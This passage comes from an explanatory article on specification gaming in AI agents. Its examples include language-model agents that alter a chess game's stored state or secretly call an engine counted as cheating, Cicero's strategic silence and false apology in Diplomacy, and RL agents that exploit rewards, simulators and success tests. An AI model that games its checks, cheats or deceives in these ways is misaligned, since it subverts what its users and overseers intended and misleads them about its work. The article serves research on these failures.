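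| Attack positions in training (December 2023) | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Attack positions in training (May 2024) | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | Cyclic | 512 | 81% |

The defenses made attacks harder, especially when KataGo searched more. But the new cyclic attacks were variations on the old one, and a human can handle all of them easily. Tseng and colleagues also replaced KataGo's type of neural network with another, and cyclic attacks beat that version too. They now suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that plays only against itself may never reach the positions that would expose its errors. Self-play also produced AlphaGo Zero's new joseki.

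### Chess players with access to the computer

A language model agent playing chess can often run commands on the computer that hosts the game. Chess moves are then only some of its possible actions, and somebody has to state or enforce the requirement to play fair. In tests published in 2025, Palisade Research, an organization that studies AI risks, told reasoning models to beat a strong chess engine. Some models altered the stored state of the game instead of winning by their moves. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues include these tests among the publicized examples of specification gaming by reasoning models, but describe the setting as a toy one.

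*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured a related behavior in newer models. Each model had to win a game of chess or Go against another model from a favorable position. A configuration file revealed how to reach a game engine, and calling the engine counted as cheating. Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro never called the engine. Claude Fable 5.1 did so in 2% of games, GPT-6 Astra in 25%, GPT-6 Sol in 82% and Grok 4.7 in 100%. DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated every time in several of the benchmark's other categories, so a low rate in games doesn't imply good conduct elsewhere. The software that connects a model to its tools also affected the rate, which rose from 50% to 94% for Muse Spark 1.3 when the researchers replaced Meta's own software with a general-purpose alternative.

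Calling an engine is less clearly wrong than rewriting the board, because a user might be happy for a model to use whatever tools it finds. Phan and colleagues examined this by rerunning another researcher's chess test with one sentence of the prompt changed. Under the original prompt, which described the aim as measuring the model's ability to beat the best chess algorithms, GPT-6 Astra consulted an engine in 90% of its 20 games, and Claude Fable 5.1 in 30%. The rates fell to 15% and 0% when the prompt described the aim as measuring chess ability "with other players". No language model can beat a top engine by its own play, so the original wording may have suggested that outside help was acceptable.

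Unclear instructions can't explain every case. When Phan and colleagues added "Don't cheat!" to their own chess prompt, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 never called the engine, but Gemini 3.8 Flash still called it in 87% of games.

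## Fairness and sportsmanship limits on game agents

An agent can win a game within the rules, without tampering with the software, and still not give its designers what they wanted. People wrote the rules of most games for human players and saw no need to forbid what no human could do. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) write in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that StarCraft II, a video game in which players build bases and command armies in real time, was designed with human limits on speed in mind, and that removing those limits changes the nature of the game. Earlier StarCraft programs had taken tens of thousands of actions per minute or viewed the whole map at once. In a racing game, an agent may get an unwanted win by knocking another car off the road.

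What counts as unfair depends on the game. Canaan, Salge and colleagues (2019), in *Leveling the Playing Field*, point out that chess would be unfair if physically stronger players got better pieces, but people don't consider weightlifting unfair for favoring the strong. AlphaGo needed a person to place its stones, and a robot arm would not have made the match fairer. Physical speed could not explain Move 37, but in a video game, quick hands and sharp eyes are part of the contest.

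Designers have tried to prevent unwanted wins by limiting what the agent sees and does, subtracting reward for bad conduct, having referees punish such conduct, and filtering the agent's choices before they take effect.

### Slower hands and narrower sight

DeepMind's StarCraft II program, AlphaStar, won all ten of its games against two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, in December 2018. It seemed to have no speed advantage. *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* reports that it had a reaction delay of 350 milliseconds and averaged 280 actions per minute, while Komincz averaged 390 and Wünsch 678.

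Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, found from the replays that average action rates were misleading. In the game Korzekwa examined most closely, Komincz was fastest early on, while switching rapidly between workers and a building without giving them orders. AlphaStar was fastest in battle, where every action counted. In other professional matches, combat peaks measured over five seconds were mostly between 200 and 350 actions per minute, and Korzekwa could not confirm that anyone had exceeded 450. AlphaStar's peak was close to 500 even in the slowest of its wins over Komincz, and it seemed to save much of its allowance for the decisive fights.

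AlphaStar stayed within its speed limit but still fought faster than a person can. Korzekwa concluded that its speed had substantially influenced the result, but found it surprisingly hard to say by how much, because that requires judging which clicks mattered.

AlphaStar also saw every visible part of the map at once in these matches. A version that had to move a camera, as people do, lost a live game to Komincz in January 2019. That version had trained for half as long as the agents that had beaten him, so the camera may not explain the loss.

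DeepMind then worked out stricter conditions with professional players and the game's publisher, Blizzard. The new AlphaStar used a camera view and could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds, including camera movements. It took about 110 milliseconds to respond to what it observed and had to decide in advance when to look next, on average 370 milliseconds later. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) explains that one of these actions can register as up to three on the game's own counter. The cap therefore still allowed, in principle, bursts of almost 800 actions per minute, but Vinyals and colleagues found that AlphaStar's actual peaks were well below those of human players, although its average rate of effective actions was slightly higher.

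They also trained agents under different caps and rated them. A higher rating means a stronger player.

| Cap on actions | Rating |
|---|---|
| None | 1,392 |
| Twice the chosen cap | 1,411 |
| Chosen cap | 1,540 |
| Half | 1,536 |
| A quarter | 1,419 |
| A tenth | 1,145 |

Agents with more freedom to act were weaker. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that these agents may have spent their training refining unit control in battle instead of learning diverse strategies. If so, the cap on actions encouraged the kind of novelty people hoped for. The test used one map, one match-up and a shortened training run, so an agent without a cap might have caught up with more training.

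The camera view did make agents weaker. Among agents that had only learned to imitate human games, those with a camera view beat one of the game's built-in opponents 87% of the time, compared with 96% for those without one.

The restricted AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of rated human players. Its best rating, 6,275, was slightly below the 6,334 that Vinyals and colleagues calculated for Wünsch, whom an earlier, less restricted version had beaten 5–0. The restrictions may not explain all of the difference between the two versions' results, since Wünsch played those five games with an army he was not used to, and the later version had to master more maps and match-ups.

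AlphaStar's strategies remained unusual. Diego "Kelazhur" Schwimer, a professional player, credited it with "strategies and a style that are entirely its own", and Komincz made a similar remark. Both had advised the project, and DeepMind published their comments. Korzekwa also found unusual play in games that AlphaStar had apparently played anonymously online, but most of it was harmful, such as placing buildings that trapped its units in its own base.

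Wünsch, who co-wrote the AlphaStar paper, thought the new conditions felt very fair. Canaan and colleagues argue that no contest could be completely fair unless the machine were essentially a flesh-and-blood human with a human history. They also cite Haomiao Huang's defense of the earlier AlphaStar. Huang argued that the research is meant to help with real-world problems, so it is good for an agent to make full use of its advantages. Slowing the program down makes sense only if the goal is to find out whether it makes better decisions than people.

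OpenAI Five, which played the team game Dota 2, had a reaction delay too. Canaan and colleagues put the 2018 version's delay at 200 milliseconds, in theory comparable to a human's. But the AI researcher Mike Cook noticed that the program interrupted spells and combined its heroes' powers in ways that looked impossible for people. A delay doesn't limit precision or shared knowledge. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) explain in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* that copies of one network controlled all five heroes, and that each copy received all the visible information at once. A human has to click around the map to collect it.

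OpenAI Five's restricted rules had a different purpose. The program supported only 17 of the game's 117 heroes, and its developers removed items that let a player control several units at once. These limits spared the developers technical work, but they also took options away from the human players and ruled out any strategy, whether brilliant or abusive, that needed one of the other 100 heroes. Under these rules, OpenAI Five beat the world champions, OG, 2–0 in April 2019. It then won 99.4% of 7,257 public games, though that figure counts 3,140 games that the humans abandoned, and one team beat it ten times in a row.

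A designer can go further and give the agent only the picture on the screen. Jaderberg and colleagues (2018), in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, did this for Capture the Flag, a team mode of the shooting game Quake III Arena. Their agents received only pixels and game points and won more often than strong human players did, so beating people at this game did not require detailed game data. Still, agents and people who see the same pixels are not on equal terms. Canaan and colleagues note that a program can judge distances on a screen more accurately than a person, while a person already knows to avoid fire.

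Wurman, Barrett and colleagues (2022) tested directly how much fast reactions help Gran Turismo Sophy, a program Sony built to race in the realistic PlayStation game Gran Turismo Sport. In *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning*, they report that it reacts in 23 to 30 milliseconds, compared with the 200 to 250 often quoted for professional athletes. They retrained it with added delays of 100, 200 and 250 milliseconds on the track where its lead over humans was smallest, and all three versions still set superhuman lap times. They ran these laps without other cars, though, and a quick reaction probably matters more in traffic.

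### What Sophy paid for a collision

Sophy's designers could not ensure clean racing by restricting its interface, because any car that can overtake can also hit another car. They relied mainly on the reward to discourage unsporting driving.

| Term | How it worked |
|---|---|
| Progress | Meters gained along the center line of the track, with nothing while off course |
| Passing | Ground gained on nearby opponents, or minus the ground lost |
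| Leaving the track | Minus the time spent off course, multiplied by the square of the speed |
| Any collision | A fixed penalty, whoever was to blame |
| Hitting a car from behind | Minus the square of the difference in velocity |
| Unsporting collision | A further fixed penalty, used on one track only |

The reward also penalized touching walls and, on two of the three tracks, sliding tires. Several details closed loopholes in advance. A driver who cuts a corner gains distance, so Sophy got no progress reward while off course, and it received a larger penalty the faster it was going. The passing term subtracted points when Sophy lost ground, so it couldn't gain reward by repeatedly falling back and overtaking the same car.

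The penalty for leaving the track does not seem to have slowed the car. When Wurman and colleagues removed it in time trials, the car left the track more often and was slower.

Collisions were much harder, because racing permits some contact and the rules on blame are ambiguous. Human officials called stewards judge each incident in context, including what happens to the cars immediately afterwards. The game's data showed Sophy only that two cars had touched. Its reward also depended on just two successive observations, a tenth of a second apart, so it was calculated before the consequences a steward would consider.

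The designers tried several formulas for blame. As the formulas became more precise, stewards and test drivers found the agent's driving much too aggressive. Wurman and colleagues don't explain why. A likely reason is that any formula for blame leaves some collisions unpenalized, so the agent has no reason to avoid them. The designers eventually penalized every collision, including those that were the other driver's fault.

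That rule can make an agent timid. Even without a collision penalty, an agent rewarded only for progress learned to collect its reward safely by following a fast opponent, so the designers added the passing term. On the Circuit de la Sarthe, the fastest of the three tracks, raising the penalty for all collisions produced very timid driving, so they added the unsporting-collision penalty there. It applied when Sophy hit a car from behind or from the side on a straight, or was in a collision on a bend, unless an opponent caused it by hitting Sophy from behind. This was still a rough model of blame, but it only added to the fixed penalty, which applied even when Sophy was not at fault.

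Sophy's behavior also depended on which opponents it trained against. A human may brake for a corner a fraction of a second earlier than Sophy would, and an agent that has raced only against copies of itself will rear-end that car. Sophy became too aggressive when it trained only against the game's slower built-in drivers, and less competitive when it trained against aggressive opponents. The designers settled on a mixture of opponents that included older versions of Sophy.

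### Stewards, test drivers and two race days

Sophy competed against top human drivers twice in 2021. On July 2 it won all three time trials, but its team of four cars lost to four of the world's best players by 86 points to 70. Sony's team then enlarged the network, changed some of the rewards, and improved the training and the mix of opponents. Sophy won the rematch on October 21 by 104 points to 52, so its collision penalties did not prevent it from beating champions.

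Sophy still did not race perfectly cleanly. In the October race at Sarthe, it received two penalties for excessive contact, while the humans received one penalty and two warnings. A driver with a penalty has to slow to 100 kilometers per hour in certain parts of the track. An agent could game this system by committing fouls whose benefit outweighs the penalty, but Sophy showed little sign of planning around penalties at all. For example, it would fight to pass an opponent who was about to have to slow down anyway.

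People also judged the agents before the races. Training produced thousands of saved policies that differed slightly in speed and sportsmanship. The designers filtered them by lap time, collisions and time off course, a committee studied the best ones, and test drivers raced against the finalists and described how it felt. This step didn't require a formula for sportsmanship. But people can assess only a few policies, so the reward still had to produce some well-behaved ones.

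Some of this caution did little to hurt Sophy's results at Sarthe. For the first 2,100 meters, the designers used a policy that handled the crowded start well, then switched to a slightly more competitive one. The leading Sophy car still hit a human's car in the first bends and fell to last place, but it came back to win. In an immediate friendly rematch, the designers used the starting policy for the whole race, and the results were similar.

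Sophy still found new driving lines under these limits. Igor Fraga, one of the time-trial drivers, said that Sophy carried more speed into corners and still left them as fast or faster, and that "it was not a possibility before because we never realized it". On the Lago Maggiore track, Valerio Gallo lost to Sophy by 114.466 seconds to 114.249, then lapped in 114.181 after seeing Sophy's line. Those were solo laps, so sportsmanship hardly mattered. The July team race is better evidence. Two Sophy cars passed two human drivers on a single corner, finding different, faster ways through while the humans protected the inside.

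*Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) lists the rewards for a later version of Sophy used as a baseline. They include a constant penalty for any collision and "a complex penalty that tries to determine collision fault". The rewards that the researchers generated automatically covered the same broad categories of progress, passing, collisions and leaving the track.

Other researchers limited the agent's perception. *A Super-human Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Autonomous Racing in Gran Turismo* (2024) treats Sophy, which has precise data about the track ahead, as the upper bound for an agent that relies on vision. In *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing in Gran Turismo* (2025), a vision-based agent raced against other cars, matched Sophy's results and outperformed a human champion. At Sarthe, however, it spent more time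 in contact with other cars than the champion did. Sophy had less contact than the vision-based agent because its precise perception helped it avoid collisions at the first corner. Removing information that a human driver wouldn't have made the race fairer in one way, but it also made the driving rougher.

According to *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), players of the commercial game Gran Turismo 7 can race against version 2.1 of Sophy in selected custom races.

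### The honest player that stopped writing

Diplomacy allows lying and betrayal, so a limit on dishonesty there goes beyond the rules. Unlike Diplodocus, Meta's program Cicero negotiated with other players in ordinary language, and its developers wanted its messages to match its plans. Zijlstra told Dharna and colleagues that this had a strategic reason, since players who lie often lose the trust they need later.

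Cicero generated several messages that were honest about its intentions, and a filter rejected those that would hurt its position. When Cicero was about to attack an ally, every honest message would have revealed the attack, so the filter rejected them all and Cicero sent nothing. It also sometimes went silent when an ally turned down its plan and proposed a worse one.

If Cicero and its ally were still working together afterwards, Cicero would often write something like "Sorry, I didn't see your message in time", and add that it would otherwise have changed its orders. Zijlstra presumes that it learned this from human games, where people often say such things after a silence. The excuse worked surprisingly well unless Cicero used it repeatedly on the same player. The ally would forgive the move as an honest mistake, and Cicero kept both the alliance and its gains.

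Dharna and colleagues describe Cicero's silence before a betrayal as something it learned to exploit. Zijlstra's account suggests a simpler cause. One requirement ruled out false messages and the other ruled out damaging ones, which left Cicero nothing to send before a betrayal, so it did not have to discover the tactic through search. The apology is more troubling because it was a false statement about the past, which a check against current plans would not catch.

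*AI Deception* (2023) argues that Cicero also broke its commitments, although Zijlstra says that it generally did not lie about what it was doing. In one game, playing as France, Cicero agreed with Germany to trick England, convinced England that it was protecting the North Sea, and then told Germany that they were ready to attack. Because the plan with Germany came first, *AI Deception* rejects the defense that Cicero was sincere with England and later changed its mind. In another game, Cicero told a player that it had a girlfriend. That lie was unrelated to its plans for the board, so comparing its messages with its plans could not have caught it.

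The limit may have weakened Cicero, but it still beat human experts. Cicero could also still betray other players, because the limit applied to its messages and not to the orders it gave its armies. If its developers had required an honest answer to every message, Cicero would have had to announce its betrayals, give them up, or find something true and harmless to say.

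## How exploits enter through rewards and simulators

Sophy's designers prevented it from collecting points by repeatedly overtaking the same car. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, OpenAI, 2016) describes an earlier racing agent that had no such safeguard and learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners by going around in circles.

### Points along the way

The boat-racing game CoastRunners gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. Most people take the goal to be finishing the race quickly, ahead of the other boats. Clark and Amodei's team assumed the score would reflect success in the race, so they included the game in an internal benchmark for racing agents.

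Their agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to arrive just as they reappeared. Despite catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way, it scored about 20% more than human players on average, and more than was possible by completing the course normally.

The loophole depended on the course layout as well as the scoring rule. Dharna and colleagues doubt the agent would have circled forever if the targets had been elsewhere or the course had lacked a lagoon. A designer who read only the scoring rule would have had little reason to expect the loophole.

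Krakovna and colleagues treat the targets as a shaping reward that changed which policy was best. A potential-based reward would not have done so. It assigns a value Φ to every situation, and for a move from situation *s* to situation *s′* it pays

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the factor by which the agent discounts reward that comes one step later. Suppose γ is 1 and Φ is the boat's distance along the course. A boat that goes from 10 to 14 and back to 10 gains 4 points and then loses 4, so it earns nothing by circling.

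Strictly speaking, this case does not involve an outcome-only reward, because the agent earned points for intermediate steps. The same is true of many others. In a 2021 NetHack competition, agents earned points for killing monsters, collecting gold and descending through the dungeon, and many of the high scorers stayed on the early levels killing monsters. Peter Whidden rewarded a Pokémon Red agent for reaching screens it had not seen before. The agent stayed in the starting town, where animated water and flowers kept producing new screens, until Whidden raised the threshold for what counted as new. Perhaps only rewards for intermediate steps cause this problem, and rewarding the final result alone would be safe.

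The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) is useful evidence here because agents found exploits both with and without extra points for damage and kills. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) turned small StarCraft II battles into a test of teamwork. Each unit on one side has its own learning agent, which sees only its surroundings, while the game's built-in AI commands the enemy. The default reward gives points for damage and kills, with a bonus for winning. A second option gives +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The first is the default because learning from wins and losses alone is prohibitively hard in most of the battles, according to *Off-Policy Correction For Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021).

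Some enemy units have shields that regenerate when they are not being damaged, and agents earned points for damaging the shields. Mikayel Samvelyan told Dharna and colleagues that the agents learned to spare these units, let their shields recover and attack again. Like the reappearing targets in the lagoon, the shields could be hit for points repeatedly.

Jakob Foerster, another of SMAC's creators, described the first experiments without shaping. The rewards were rising, and the team thought its agents were learning to fight. When the researchers looked at the behavior, they saw that the agents were running out of the area where the software let them control their units. StarCraft's built-in AI then took control, fought fairly well, and won battles for them. The team changed the software so that the built-in AI could no longer take over.

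This reward was accurate, since the agents' side did win. But the designers also wanted the learning agents to do the fighting, and they relied on the environment to enforce that, which it did not. Removing the shaping reward prevents a different kind of loophole, so it would not have fixed this one.

It can also make an exploit harder to notice. SMAC's main measure is the win rate, and a battle that reaches the time limit counts as a defeat, so agents that farmed shields until time ran out would have had a high reward but a poor win rate. Agents that handed over control raised both the reward and the win rate, so somebody had to watch them play to notice the exploit.

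The win-or-lose reward may even have favored the exploit. If agents almost never win by fighting, but running away lets a competent program win for them, then running away may be the first way they succeed. This is a guess based on a single account, and nobody has measured how often agents exploit SMAC under each reward.

### Forts, ramps and surfing boxes

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained two teams to play hide-and-seek in a physics simulator with walls, movable boxes and ramps. The reward depended almost entirely on the outcome. At each step, the hiders got +1 if the seekers could see none of them and −1 otherwise, and the seekers got the opposite. Agents got no reward for touching objects. They could grab objects or lock them in place, and only the team that had locked an object could unlock it. For the first 40%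 of each game, the seekers could not move and neither team received a reward.

The teams learned by playing each other, so each new strategy gave the other side a new problem to solve.

| Games played | New behavior | Status |
|---|---|---|
| From the start | Seekers chase and hiders run away | Wanted |
| About 25 million | Hiders lock boxes together to build forts | Wanted |
| About 100 million | Seekers use ramps to jump into the forts | Wanted |
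| About 110 million | Hiders drag the ramps to the edge and lock them there | Wanted, and expected to be the last stage |
| About 380 million | Seekers "surf" on boxes to reach the forts | Relied on unrealistic physics |
| Later | Hiders lock all the boxes before building | A legitimate defense against surfing |

To surf, a seeker brought a box to one of the locked ramps, climbed the ramp onto the box, grabbed the box and rode it to the fort. The simulator let agents move themselves even when they were not standing on the ground, and a box moved with the agent that held it. The researchers had predicted the forts, according to Quanta Magazine, but had not expected the surfing.

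Agents found other faults. Hiders learned to push a ramp into a corner at the right angle, so that it went through the wall and out of the seekers' reach. Packt Hub also reports that seekers ran at a wall with a ramp and launched themselves upward. In early versions without a boundary, hiders could run away forever while holding something to hide behind. The designers added walls and a penalty of 10 points for going too far outside the play area.

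The hiders could keep a ramp from the seekers by locking it at the edge or by pushing it through the wall. Both methods earned the same reward, although the designers had provided the lock and had not intended the wall to let anything through.

Baker and colleagues count surfing as one of the six stages that show how competition can drive agents to invent strategies. In their discussion, they also list it among the unwanted behaviors that future environments should prevent. Both judgments make sense because surfing is evidence that the agents kept looking for new strategies, but it would be useless to a real robot, which cannot drag a box across the floor while standing on it.

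Simplifying the simulator was a poor way to prevent surfing because it also removed most of the interesting play. When the researchers removed the walls but left the other features random, the surfing disappeared and only four stages remained, presumably the first four. When they also reduced each team to one agent, only two stages remained, and the hiders ran away using boxes as movable shields. A rule that agents can push themselves only when on the ground would probably have prevented the surfing without affecting the forts and ramps.

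In a variant of the game, the hiders surprised the researchers without exploiting faulty physics. Seekers earned points by eating food, and hiders lost as many points as the seekers gained. The researchers expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food. Instead, before the seekers could move, the hiders pushed them into a corner and walled them in with boxes. Baker and colleagues called the strategy extremely efficient, though human players might consider it unsporting.

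### Bodies that fell, slid and twitched

Karl Sims's 1994 virtual creatures show how starting conditions can contain a loophole. Sims evolved both the bodies and the controllers of creatures made of connected blocks. Lehman and colleagues report that the fitness function for moving on land was average ground speed over ten simulated seconds. Sims hoped for clever limbs or snake-like movement, but the creatures evolved to be tall and rigid and fell over, some somersaulting to travel farther.

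A tall creature began each trial with potential energy that it could turn into speed by falling. Falling obeyed the laws of physics, and the speed measurement was correct. Sims removed the advantage by giving the creatures time to settle before scoring began.

Other creatures exploited errors in the simulator. It calculated movement in small time steps, and errors built up when something moved fast. Some swimmers used this to propel themselves at impossible speeds by twitching small body parts. Some jumpers knocked two of their own corners together, which triggered a collision bug that threw them into the air. After Sims fixed these faults, evolution still produced many interesting ways to move.

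Correcting the score did not always work so well. Peter Krcah later bred creatures to jump, scoring them by the maximum height of their center of gravity. Some evolved into tall, motionless towers. Krcah then scored creatures by how far their initially lowest block rose above the ground. Evolution produced creatures with a heavy head on a long pole that fell head first and swung their foot into the air.

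A designer can gain or lose by restricting the environment, as an experiment with a simulated humanoid shows. Simulations of walking usually restart when the robot's torso drops below a certain height. This saves computing time and stops a fall from obscuring the value of the good steps before it. Sumeet Batra and colleagues removed the cutoff to see what their algorithm would find. It looked for varied ways of moving and sorted them by the proportion of time each foot touched the ground. The researchers thought a value of zero was impossible, but the humanoid fell over and used its hips to slide forward, with its torso and hands in the air and its feet hardly touching the ground.

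Dharna and colleagues call this an exploit and group it with the physics bugs in hide-and-seek, although Batra's account mentions no bug. The team wanted varied movement and had removed the cutoff on purpose, so by its standards the slide looks more like a discovery, though someone who needed a walking robot would put the cutoff back.

### Fireballs that never formed

People had programmed the simulators for the creatures and the humanoid. David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber instead trained neural networks to imitate part of the video game Doom. One network compressed each picture, and another predicted what would happen next. A small controller then learned to play inside this imitation, which took less computation to run than the real game.

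In early experiments, the controller found a way of moving that, in some runs, stopped the monsters from shooting any fireballs. If a fireball started to form, the controller moved in a way that made it disappear. The player's movements don't have these effects in the real game.

Ha and Schmidhuber attributed the exploits to the controller's access to the predicting network's internal state. A Doom player sees only the screen, but the controller in effect had access to the game's memory, which made it easier to find movements that manipulated the predictions. They added that such a policy usually fails in the real game because it reaches situations unlike those the network learned from. This is an example of extremal Goodhart in which the policy is optimized against a simulator instead of a score.

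Ha and Schmidhuber could test a controller in the original game, where surviving for a long time would be good evidence of skill. Hide-and-seek existed only in its simulator, so the researchers had to decide for themselves which of its physical rules were mistakes.

### The Oracle that wasn't there

The test for success can be wrong even when the reward is for the right outcome and the simulator runs as intended. One task in NetHack is to reach the Oracle, a character several levels down in the dungeon. To get there, an agent has to fight, navigate and survive for a long time, and earlier learning methods often failed.

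In *Motif* (2023), Martin Klissarov and colleagues trained a reward model on a language model's judgments of what looks like progress in NetHack. They then trained an agent on this model's reward and the reward for reaching the Oracle. The agent reached an unprecedented success rate of 40%, but when the researchers watched it play, they saw that it stayed on the first level.

The agent hunted down a monster called a yellow mold, killed and ate it, and then began to hallucinate. In NetHack, hallucination makes every monster on the screen keep changing its appearance at random, so a nearby monster often ended up looking like the Oracle. The success test checked only whether the Oracle's symbol was next to the agent, so it recorded a success. Checking the Oracle's true position in the game's memory would have avoided these false successes.

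According to Dharna and colleagues, no earlier algorithm tested on this task had found the trick. Klissarov's team suspected that the language model's guidance helped the agent explore more deeply and find rarer features of the game. *Motif* calls the result "misalignment by composition" because it arose when the researchers combined the two rewards. A plausible reading is that the guidance made the agent competent enough to find and eat the mold, and the faulty test, which had seemed reliable with weaker agents, rewarded it for doing so.

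Skill can also lead an agent away from a loophole. OpenAI researchers trained a Minecraft agent on videos of people playing, then rewarded it for obtaining items on the way to harder goals. A glitch let the agent make an item appear in its inventory without crafting it. The reward function counted the item, but the agent couldn't use it for anything. The agent learned the glitch and never made a pickaxe. A version trained on only the first few minutes of human games, when players make basic tools, did not get stuck on the glitch.

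The researchers attributed this to the second version's better basic crafting skills. An agent that can make a real crafting table can go on to earn larger rewards, which the fake table doesn't lead to. In the Oracle task, the fake success earned as much reward as a real one and took less work, so a better agent had no incentive to give it up.

### A controller that worked

Krakovna and colleagues argue that exploits of simulator bugs are relevant to the real world, even though it has no physics bugs. The exploits result from designers' false assumptions, which people also make about real systems. The designer of a traffic management program, for example, might assume that the routing software has no security flaws. Evolved circuits have used physical effects that their designers did not consider, and program searches have tampered with the code that scores them.

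The fusion controller that used coils meant for another purpose did nothing of this kind. The reactor was a tokamak, which confines hot plasma with magnetic fields, and physicists at the Swiss Plasma Center had spent years perfecting its conventional controllers. When the first neural network controller kept the plasma stable for two seconds, they were in awe because "they thought it wasn't possible", according to Martin Riedmiller, a lead researcher on the project.

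The plasma really was stable, so neither a faulty measurement nor a simulator error can explain the success. Riedmiller recalled that the physicists agreed the controller had found a new control strategy, but asked the team never to use it again because they feared the strain would eventually break the machine.

Engineers already knew not to use the coils this way, so nobody had thought to write the rule down, and the reward didn't account for wear on the equipment. A two-second run can show that a controller can hold a plasma, but damage from repeated strain might appear only after many such runs. The physicists recognized the danger from the controller's method, before the result gave them any reason to reject it.

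## Evolved antennas and circuits

Artificial evolution can also design physical devices. A search that tests every candidate on a real chip cannot exploit flaws in a simulator, but its designs may depend on that particular chip, the temperature or other equipment in the room. Three well-documented designs depended on such conditions to different degrees. An antenna worked in a simulator, in a test chamber and in space. A circuit worked best on the patch of silicon where it had evolved. A supposed oscillator turned out to be amplifying radio signals from nearby computers.

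### An antenna for a small satellite

NASA's Space Technology 5 (ST5) mission launched three satellites of about 25 kilograms each to measure the effects of solar activity on Earth's magnetosphere. *Evolutionary Design of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission* (Lohn, Linden and colleagues, 2003) lists the antenna requirements. Each antenna had to weigh less than 165 grams, fit into a cylinder about 15 centimeters high and wide, and work at two frequencies, one for sending and one for receiving. It also needed a *gain* of at least 0 decibels in every direction between 40 and 80 degrees from its axis. Gain measures how strongly an antenna sends or receives in a given direction, and 0 decibels here is the level of an ideal antenna that radiates equally in all directions.

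Based on experience, the team restricted the search to wire antennas with four identical arms, so evolution had to design only one arm. The team ran two evolutionary algorithms that described this arm in different ways. One used a small program with commands to add a piece of wire or to turn, and the wire branched wherever the program did. The other used a list of coordinates for the bends in an unbranched wire, so an arm with four segments took 12 numbers.

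For the branching arms, the fitness function multiplied three penalties, and lower products were better. The first penalty rose with the share of the signal reflected where the antenna joined its cable. The second added up how far the gain fell below 0.5 decibels in directions sampled every five degrees. The third added a fixed amount for each sampled direction where the gain was zero or less. The team aimed for 0.5 decibels instead of the required 0 to allow for errors in the simulator. For the unbranched arms, the score depended only on gain.

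Lohn and colleagues took other precautions against designs that worked only in simulation. For the branching arms, the program scored each design several times, with small random changes to the angles and the thickness of the wire, and kept the worst score, so designs that had to be built perfectly scored badly. To save time, the team first simulated the satellite's surface as an infinite plane, then simulated the best designs again on a surface of the real shape and size. Finally, the team built and measured the best antenna from each algorithm.

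The best branching antenna had an "unusual organic-looking structure" that Lohn and colleagues thought an expert would probably not have produced. They call it fully compliant with the requirements, although it reflected slightly too much of the signal in the test chamber. They blamed this on a mismatch with the test equipment and expected a proper connection to fix it.

A contractor had meanwhile designed a helix-shaped antenna by conventional methods. Linden, Hornby and colleagues compared the two types on a model of the satellite, which carries one antenna on top and one underneath. Two helices achieved 38% efficiency, a helix with an evolved antenna 80%, and two evolved antennas 93%. The evolved antenna also took about three person-months to design and build, compared with five for the helix. The comparison was not quite even, because the contractor had designed for an alternative gain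 pattern that the mission's managers were willing to accept. But Hornby, Lohn and Linden (2011), in *Computer-Automated Evolution of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission*, report that the best antennas from both algorithms outperformed the contractor's.

While the evolved antenna was going through its flight tests, NASA moved the mission to a much lower orbit, so the antenna now also needed some gain within 40 degrees of its axis. The four-armed design was no longer acceptable because its symmetry kept it from sending any signal straight along the axis. The team had restricted the search to antennas with four identical arms, which ruled out every design that would have worked, so changing the fitness function alone could not have fixed the problem.

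The team switched to a single unbranched arm, partly because branching arms had been hard to build precisely. It also set a separate target for each angle. Because the satellites spin, it replaced the third penalty with one for uneven gain around the axis. According to *Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas*, a NASA summary of the project, the team designed, built and tested two new antennas within a month. One of the designs flew on all three satellites on March 22, 2006, and became the first computer-evolved hardware in space.

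### A chip that told two tones apart

In the 1990s, Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex gave evolution much more freedom. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* describes his experiment on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip made of small logic cells that software can configure and connect in different ways. The search could use a 10 by 10 corner of the chip's 64 by 64 cells. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz square wave from a 10 kHz one by outputting a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other.

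Thompson didn't allow a clock or external components that could time the input, either of which would have made the task easy. A signal passes through a cell in a few nanoseconds, while one cycle of the tones lasts about 100,000 times longer, and many people thought the task was impossible.

Each candidate was a string of 1,800 bits that set the cells and their connections. The program started with 50 random strings, loaded each one onto the real chip and scored it. It copied the best string unchanged into the next generation and filled the other 49 places by recombining and mutating high-scoring strings. Each test took about five seconds, so 5,000 generations took two to three weeks.

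In each test, the circuit heard five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and an instrument added up the output voltage over each burst. If S₁ is the sum of its readings for the 1 kHz bursts and S₁₀ the sum for the 10 kHz bursts, then

fitness = |k₁S₁ − k₂S₁₀| / 10.

The constants k₁ and k₂ differ by less than 1%, but the experiment depended on the difference. With equal constants, a circuit that passed its input straight to its output earned a small score, because the instrument responded slightly differently to the two frequencies. Evolution got stuck on these useless circuits. Before the successful run, Thompson closed this loophole in the evaluator by adjusting the constants until such circuits scored zero.

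| Generation | Output of the best circuit |
|---|---|
| First | A constant 5 volts, whatever the tone |
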